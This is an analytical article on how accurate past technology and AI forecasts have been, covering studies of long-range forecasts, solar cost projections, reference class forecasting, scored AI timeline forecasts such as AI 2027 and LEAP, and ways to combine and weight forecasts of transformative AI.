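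The first round of BryceTech's retrospective analysis checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of nine attributes clearly affected accuracy: the method used and how far ahead the forecast looked. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. A larger round in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that numerical trends did better than opinion.

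Open Philanthropy then paid for a third round, limited to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents include a NASA report on the future of space technology, a survey of expert opinion by the American research institute RAND, and *Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of the world economy.

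| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Average error in the date, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

*Results from Mullins for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. Mullins puts the success rate of a random guess at 21%.*

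Forecasts based on numerical trends beat those based on scenarios or expert opinion by margins too large to be luck. The comparison with models matters more here, because models are the nearest equivalent to Cotra's method, but the evidence that trends beat models is weak. The ten-point gap between trends and models could be chance (p = 0.10), and when the predicted events did happen, the models' dates were slightly closer than the trends'.

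Even that gap depends on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which supplied 28 of the 80 trend forecasts. Nineteen of those succeeded. Without them, the success rate for trends falls to about 37%, the same as for models. The experts' poor result comes almost entirely from the RAND survey, which supplied 60 of their 61 forecasts. Forecasters also applied the methods to different subjects. Only 18% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, and forecasters seldom used numerical trends for economic questions, so more of the hard questions were left to models.

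The third round also contradicts part of the first. About a third of the events that experts predicted happened at some point, compared with two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends, so these experts were worse at predicting whether something would happen as well as when. Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. The experts' success rate was below that of a guess, though not by enough to rule out chance.

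### What counts as a correct forecast

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the third round, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he explains that the analysts treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, and the analysts marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the error was fairly small, but the analysts marked this forecast wrong too because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

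He also found that old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can compute a log score for them. Without a simple forecast made at the time to compare against, nobody can tell whether a 40% success rate is good, because that rate would be excellent for surprising predictions but terrible for obvious ones.

The 30% rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts, so a 30-year forecast can be nine years out and still count as a success. Mullins found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as ten-year ones (36% and 34%), but this doesn't mean they were as precise.

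The scoring rule can greatly change how accurate forecasts appear. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) rated 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 as 76% accurate. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts and gave partial credit to those that were partly right. A forecast counted as correct if anyone in the world had a working system by 2020, even an experimental one, so a technology could arrive ten years early and still count.

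That is a reasonable test of whether the army was funding the right research, but a weak test of the forecasts' timing. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, and one of their five sources was a novel. They think their most serious omission was not counting technologies the forecasters had failed to predict. Because of that omission, a forecaster who made only safe predictions would have scored very well.

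The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% to be accurate.

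| Study | Forecasts checked | Years ahead | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Up to 10 | Date within 30% | 38% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | 11 or more | Date within 30% | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Date within 30% | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Experts' average rating | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Working system exists by 2020 | 76% |

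*The two rows for Fye and colleagues divide the same 310 forecasts by length.*

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this as roughly their confidence in each item. If they gave every item 92.5% and 45 of the 100 came true, their average log score was −1.46. The list was useful as a guide to what might happen, but giving every item 50% would have scored better, at −0.69.

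Forecasts about information technology did well in both studies. Albright's judges marked about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and fewer than half of those in any other field. For Kott and Perconti, the figures were 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is encouraging for forecasts of chip prices but less so for forecasts of transformative AI, because the successes were things like widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, for which the technology already existed in 1967.

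### Two verdicts on futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) chose to assess the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are not remembered for being right. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions, most of them at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky calls their record mediocre but not hopeless. Since they were mostly guessing off the cuff, he thinks their record is a reason to take more careful forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

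Dan Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and was much harsher. He scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7%, compared with the 86% Kurzweil had claimed, and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. The people who did better, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject in depth and had learned from earlier mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who were right.

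Assessments of past forecasts disagree partly because they sampled different people and partly because of how they marked the forecasts. Karnofsky, citing other assessments, puts Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong objected that the graders had marked this prediction as incorrect, although a person first went into space only 12 years later.

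In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was rising by 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the increase was slowing. Extending the measured trend would have produced a far better forecast. Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that progress in nearly everything accelerates.

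He made a similar assumption about computer chips, even though engineers already knew that the recent burst of unusually fast progress could not last. Knowing the mechanism would have helped him there, and that is the best argument for models. But an accelerating curve, such as the one in *AI 2027*, also needs a good mechanism to justify it when the data alone fit steady growth.

### Solar power

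Energy costs are the closest test of whether detailed models or simple trends forecast better, because modellers, experts and people extending trends all forecast the same costs, and the actual costs are now known.

Detailed energy models simulate how a whole economy uses power, based on assumptions about demand, policy, how fast companies can build, and how cheap each technology can get. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate cuts the cost by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate, which would have left the cost about four times too high.

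The simple alternatives use one of two rules. Under a generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles. The two rules give the same forecast as long as total production grows at a steady rate. For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and total production grows 30% a year, total production doubles every 2.6 years and the cost falls about 8% a year.

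In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on the costs of 62 technologies. For various past dates, they forecast later costs from earlier data and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production of most technologies grew at a steady rate. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, so a forecaster without a good one loses little by using Moore's law.

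Experts did worse than these rules. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested past expert forecasts for six energy technologies against the forecasts the two rules would have given at the time, which the title calls "model-based". The observed 2019 costs fell within the rules' ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges, and the rules' central forecasts were also closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost every case.

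The detailed models did worse largely because the modellers had added limits by hand. Many set a minimum cost for solar power, and real costs soon fell below it. They also limited how fast companies could install panels. Together, these seemingly prudent limits overrode decades of data. Cotra did much the same when she adjusted the measured rate of algorithmic progress downwards.

This doesn't show that splitting a forecast into parts was the mistake, because Wright's law also splits the forecast, into production and the cost reduction per doubling of production, and it did slightly better than Moore's law. The better rule seems to be that each part should follow its measured trend unless there is strong evidence against it. The evidence also comes from an overlapping group of researchers, since Doyne Farmer and Rupert Way each co-wrote two of these three papers.

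Extrapolating trends has also failed for energy use. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Most of those made from 1950 to 1980 were too high, because forecasters hadn't foreseen how much energy efficiency would improve after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Spending on AI looks more like energy use than like the cost of solar panels, because it depends on what people choose to buy and can change quickly when prices or policy do.

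The solar result is most useful for forecasting measured inputs to transformative AI, such as the price of compute, and much less useful for forecasting its arrival date. The nearest equivalent for solar would be the year it became cheaper than coal power, which a forecaster could work out by extending two cost trends until they crossed. This method can't give a date for transformative AI, however accurately the trends in compute or time horizon are extended, because nobody has measured how much compute, or how long a time horizon, it requires.

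### Base rates for projects

The best evidence for base rates comes from projects that people have done many times. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team that Kahneman joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished after eight years.

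The expert already knew this when he gave his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others. People don't automatically use a base rate, even when they know it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this idea into a procedure. He and his colleagues found that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years, which suggests that planners were not learning from them or had reasons to repeat them.

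Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out how far their costs exceeded their estimates.
3. Raise the new estimate by enough to make the chance of an overrun acceptable.

An early use of reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate using the record of similar projects, was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had estimated £255 million, or £320 million with a margin for surprises. Half of the comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Adding those overruns to the £255 million gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh changed the scheme, and in 2014 it opened a shorter route than planned, for £776 million. The final cost isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but the correction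 was in the right direction and probably much too small.

Engineers using this method still add up the cost of track, stations and land, then use the base rate to correct the total for the errors such estimates usually contain. Davidson's calculation, by contrast, uses a base rate instead of a model. A closer equivalent for AI would be to shift a compute model's date by the typical error of similar models in the past. But forecasters have hundreds of finished railways and no finished AGI projects, so they don't know how large that correction should be, or even whether it should make the date earlier or later.

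Base rates also do well against experts in politics. In Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts, experts had trouble beating extrapolated base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) later scored some forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

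They also tested how much the scores depended on luck by recalculating them as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had happened, so even 25 years of outcomes can be a small sample.

### Predictions of AI before 2020

Forecasts about AI have also failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had earlier predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

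In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts' predictions and as earlier predictions that had already failed.

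The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column for expertise, and the researchers agreed that they had misread a column recording how each person had reached a date. The clustering around 20 years doesn't depend on that column. It may partly reflect who makes public predictions, since someone who expects AI in a century has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts found that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements.

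Counting the failures is also misleading because AGI has not yet arrived, so the only predictions that can have failed are those that were too early. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, and that in 1995 a group of forecasters predicted dates spread evenly from 2005 to 2065. Their median would be exactly right, but more than a third of their predictions would have failed by the end of 2026.

Compute-based predictions from the 1990s mostly gave dates for AGI between 2010 and 2030. Those with the earliest dates have failed, as Simon's did, and Luu's low score for Kurzweil's other predictions gives no reason to trust the rest. But if AGI arrives around 2030, the predictions with the latest dates will have been about right more than thirty years in advance, with fewer inputs than Cotra used.

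## Scoring forecasts of AI progress, then combining methods

Nobody can yet score predictions that AGI will arrive around 2030. But since 2022, hundreds of people have made numerical forecasts on shorter-term questions about AI, and many of those questions now have answers.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the rules rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

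By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to the actual results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
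| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure counts as one forecast, the average log score is −2.6 for the superforecasters and −1.6 for the experts. The experts typically gave the outcomes nearly three times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though both groups gave the Olympiad result less than a one in ten chance of coming so soon.

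The experts' lead didn't extend beyond AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters weren't skeptical of new technology in general, either. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30.

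The typical individual in the tournament did not beat two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

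### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a successor to the tournament, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of AI company heads.

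So far the panel has usually predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

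A reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the benchmark made AI's improvement look larger than it was.

The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those of the AI Futures Project. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

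The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive. Among the cases in which it does, the experts put 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. An overall 50% chance corresponds to 62.5% of those cases (0.5/0.8 = 0.625), which is halfway between the two, so their unconditional median is around 2057.

The question is also about what other panellists will think, which is slightly different from whether AGI will exist. The institute has already had to revise its launch report to correct an error about a question framed this way.

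### Forecasts by people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI and were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines could beat human workers at every task. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
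| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but badly on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they saw, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the true one. The outdated starting figure and their low growth forecast each explain about half of the miss.

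The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Their average log score was −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge skill.

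Cotra came third of the 421, even though most of the inputs to her 2020 model had been too slow. Those inputs were five years older than her ranked forecasts, so we can learn little about her method by comparing the two.

### The older, slower trend

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

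Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but by his figures AI had reached 53% at the end of 2025.

Two mistakes account for much of this. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought about gains in benchmark scores as points instead of ratios. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the comparable gain from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

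The panel's forecast of time horizons in spring 2026 fits the same explanation. The survey asked what length of task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would double 1.2 times in the remaining 8.4 months, reaching 3.4 hours (1.5 × 2^1.2). The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

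If the time horizon doubles every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had just adopted, the same calculation gives 6.4 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. The panellists may have reached 3.4 hours in some other way, and an outdated starting point again made the forecast worse.

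Forecasts of acceleration can also be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps enough to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about two hours 17 minutes that month, and he lengthened his timelines. METR's estimates passed eight hours about half a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, so his log score is −2.66 if the solution holds up.

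The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. On the same condition, that forecast scores −0.51, which looks respectable only because the deadline was so distant. A question with a single deadline doesn't penalise forecasters for expecting the event 13 years too late, so it is better to ask for probabilities at several dates.

### Grading *AI 2027*

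In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made an unusually large number of checkable predictions. They based the scenario on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the numerical predictions by speed, where 1x means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means they moved half as fast. The figure they published in February 2026, 65%, is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they thought the category average was the better guide.

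Some quantities grew faster than the scenario predicted, and others grew more slowly. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

Time horizons were at either 1.04x or 0.66x, depending on which curve counts as the forecast. The higher figure uses a typical run of the project's model, and the lower one uses the curve in the graph that the project originally shared, which contained an error.

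In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress overall was running at 70% to 90% of its scenario's pace. Some of the rise from its earlier estimate may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. The scenario's largest error concerned how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid 2026, and the forecasters thought they would have heard if this had happened.

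Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace of progress turns that pace into a date. The scenario has AI automating coding around the turn of 2027, about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 27 months, until mid 2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028. These dates assume that progress follows the scenario's path, only more slowly. The predictions graded so far cover a period of fairly steady progress, while the scenario's dates for superintelligence depend on a sharp acceleration during 2027.

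The estimated speed-up from AI changed most. In August the project thought the speed-up was well behind the scenario, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures on Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

These grades come from the forecasters themselves. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the project's own figure of 70% to 90%. He adds that the scenario underestimated revenue growth, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

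### Why the scores say little about methods

This record doesn't establish that trends forecast better than base rates or models, because most entrants never stated a method. Of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, 33 explained their revenue forecasts, and 22 of those explanations were vague, such as a remark about extrapolating previous trends without naming one. LEAP collects far more explanations, and Murphy and colleagues read 1.7 million words of them, but they were looking for the reasons people expected fast or slow progress and didn't score one method against another.

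Groups also differ in more than method. The experts who beat the superforecasters on AI in 2022 knew more about AI and may also have been more enthusiastic about it. *AI 2027* mixed so many methods that its score can't be credited to any one of them. The only explicit method scored alongside these groups is the tournament's trend rule. It did well across all 38 questions, but most of them had nothing to do with AI.

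Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who has the right date for AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mostly about how much benchmark scores matter, so benchmark results are unlikely to settle their dispute.

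### Scoring the 2020 and 2021 forecasts in advance

Cotra and Davidson did state their methods, and we can now work out how each forecast will score. Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 overall and 15% when he measured time by growth in compute. In 2022, Cotra described her 2020 estimate for transformative AI by 2036 as roughly 15%. For dates after 2036, the next table uses the 2050 probabilities in Epoch AI's review of timelines, 47% for Cotra and 11% for Davidson.

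| Outcome | Davidson, overall | Davidson, compute clock | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2036 | −2.53 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| No arrival by 2036 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Arrival from 2037 to 2050 | −3.5 | | −1.1 |
| No arrival by 2050 | −0.12 | | −0.63 |

*Log scores (natural logarithms), treating AGI and transformative AI as arriving together.*

Cotra's detailed compute model and Davidson's base rate that counts growth in compute would score the same whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036, so a question about that year can't show which method forecasts better.

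Arrival between 2037 and 2050 would be far more informative, because Cotra gave it about 32% and Davidson about 3%. Her score would be 2.4 better than his, almost four times her margin for an arrival by 2036. Arrival before 2030 would hardly separate them, but both would score much worse than anyone who had given it 50%.

Neither of the two older forecasts gave a high probability to transformative AI by 2036. A forecaster in 2026 might reasonably say 60%, which would score −0.51 if it arrives by then and −0.92 if it doesn't. Ranking this forecast against the older ones would be unfair, but someone deciding what to believe today can still combine all three.

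### Evidence that combining helps

Armstrong and Green recommend in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* using several methods on the same problem and combining the results, which they report can cut errors by as much as 50%. Their list of 15 methods worth using includes decomposition and extrapolation. The typical gain is smaller than 50%, and their evidence comes mostly from forecasts that can be checked sooner than forecasts of transformative AI. The improvement of one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament came from pooling different people's forecasts, and nobody knows how many methods those people used.

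Under the logarithmic score, the average of several probability forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of their individual scores, because the logarithm curves downwards. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the best individual forecast, and averaging helps only a little when the forecasts share the same error.

The choice of forecasters to pool also matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, while a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08.

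### Probabilities or log odds

Forecasts should answer the same question before they are combined. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, while others allow for government intervention. Suppose a forecast gives 65% by 2036 on the first assumption, the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 20%, and the probability by 2036 with a slowdown is 40%. The figure comparable with the other forecasts is then 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%.

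Take Davidson's 8% and 15% together with that 60%. There are two common ways to average them. One is to average the probabilities, which gives 83%/3, or 28%. The other is to average the log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three values are −2.44, −1.73 and 0.41, and their average is −1.26. Converting back gives odds of 0.284 to 1, or 22%.

| Way of combining | Result | Score if it arrives by 2036 | Score if it doesn't |
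|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the three scores) | | −1.65 | −0.39 |
| Average probability | 28% | −1.28 | −0.32 |
| Average log odds | 22% | −1.51 | −0.25 |

Averaging log odds beats the forecasts' average score by 0.14 whether or not transformative AI arrives, while averaging probabilities beats it by 0.36 if transformative AI arrives and 0.06 if it doesn't. The choice matters most when a forecaster is very confident. If the 8% forecast were 0.1%, the average probability would drop only to 25%, but the log-odds average would fall from 22% to 6%. A single forecast of zero would make the log-odds average zero.

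Averaging log odds suits people who have all looked at the same evidence and made different errors, especially if the confident ones have good reason to be confident. Averaging probabilities is better for rival theories, because if three theories each have a one in three chance of being right, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities they imply. A base rate, a compute model and an extended trend are closer to rival theories, so averaging probabilities is the better default here, though calculating both is worthwhile. The August forecast by Lifland and colleagues takes this approach, mixing the distributions from its three methods.

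### Choosing weights

Equal weights are a reasonable start, but they don't suit the three numbers above because Davidson's 8% already includes his 15% from the compute clock, one of the versions he combined. Counting both gives his framework two-thirds of the weight. Weighting only the 8% and the 60% equally raises the average from 28% to 34%, and the log-odds average from 22% to 27%.

The AI Futures forecasters estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. They gave uplift the most weight because they had a better idea of the level an Automated Coder needs on that measure than on the other two. They also thought uplift grew more steadily as effective compute increased. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

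A forecaster who includes the base rate in the mixture has to choose its weight on similar grounds. Davidson's framework has a clear endpoint and few assumptions, but it uses none of the measured progress since 2021. That is a reason to give it a small weight in 2026, perhaps 10% or 20%, and a larger one for questions about 2060, where today's trends are a poorer guide.

### Finding what moves the answer

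Vary each input and each weight over a plausible range, one at a time. Starting from the equal-weight average of 28%:

| What changes | Range tried | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's overall forecast | 1% to 18% | 25% to 31% |
| His compute-clock forecast | 2% to 25% | 23% to 31% |
| The 2026 forecast | 40% to 80% | 21% to 34% |
| Weight on the 2026 forecast | 20% to 60% | 21% to 41% |

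The weight given to the recent forecast affects the combined forecast more than any individual forecast does. It is therefore more useful to examine whether recent trends deserve more trust than a long record of failure than to adjust the first-trial probability.

Weights matter much less when the methods agree. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, so almost any weighting would have produced the same median.

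### Allowing for model error

A model's output doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. The AI Futures forecasters each used judgement to correct for this. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the project's previous model, but he made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model had been tested more. Kokotajlo treated the grading of *AI 2027* as a fourth method, which moved his date one month earlier.

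Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, in line with his cut from 70% to 60% for January 2030. He had reasons to forecast an earlier date, including early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement on one set of tasks. He also had reasons to forecast a later date, such as the possibility that AI systems' unreliability would limit their usefulness as coders.

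A forecaster can make such a correction explicit by adding an "everything else" forecast to the mixture. Halstead's figures match a 75% weight on the model and a 25% weight on an alternative that gives 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Writing out the alternative makes it easier to argue about. If 30% by 2030 looks too high given that the model is wrong, the cut should have been larger.

Widening a forecast to allow for a model's errors is different from moving it later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how its forecasters adapted the *AI 2027* model in 2025 and put the superhuman coder at 2032, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. During 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards that date, Lifland as far as early 2032. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that in April 2026 he and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a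 half earlier. FutureSearch moved only to 2031. The delays FutureSearch added were real possibilities, but so was faster progress, and a forecaster who only adds delays ignores the ways the model could be too slow.

### Reweighting after a failed prediction

When an interim prediction fails, a method should lose more weight the less probability it gave to what happened. Suppose new evidence is six times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then raises the three forecasts from 8%, 15% and 60% to 34%, 51% and 90%, with a simple average of 59%.

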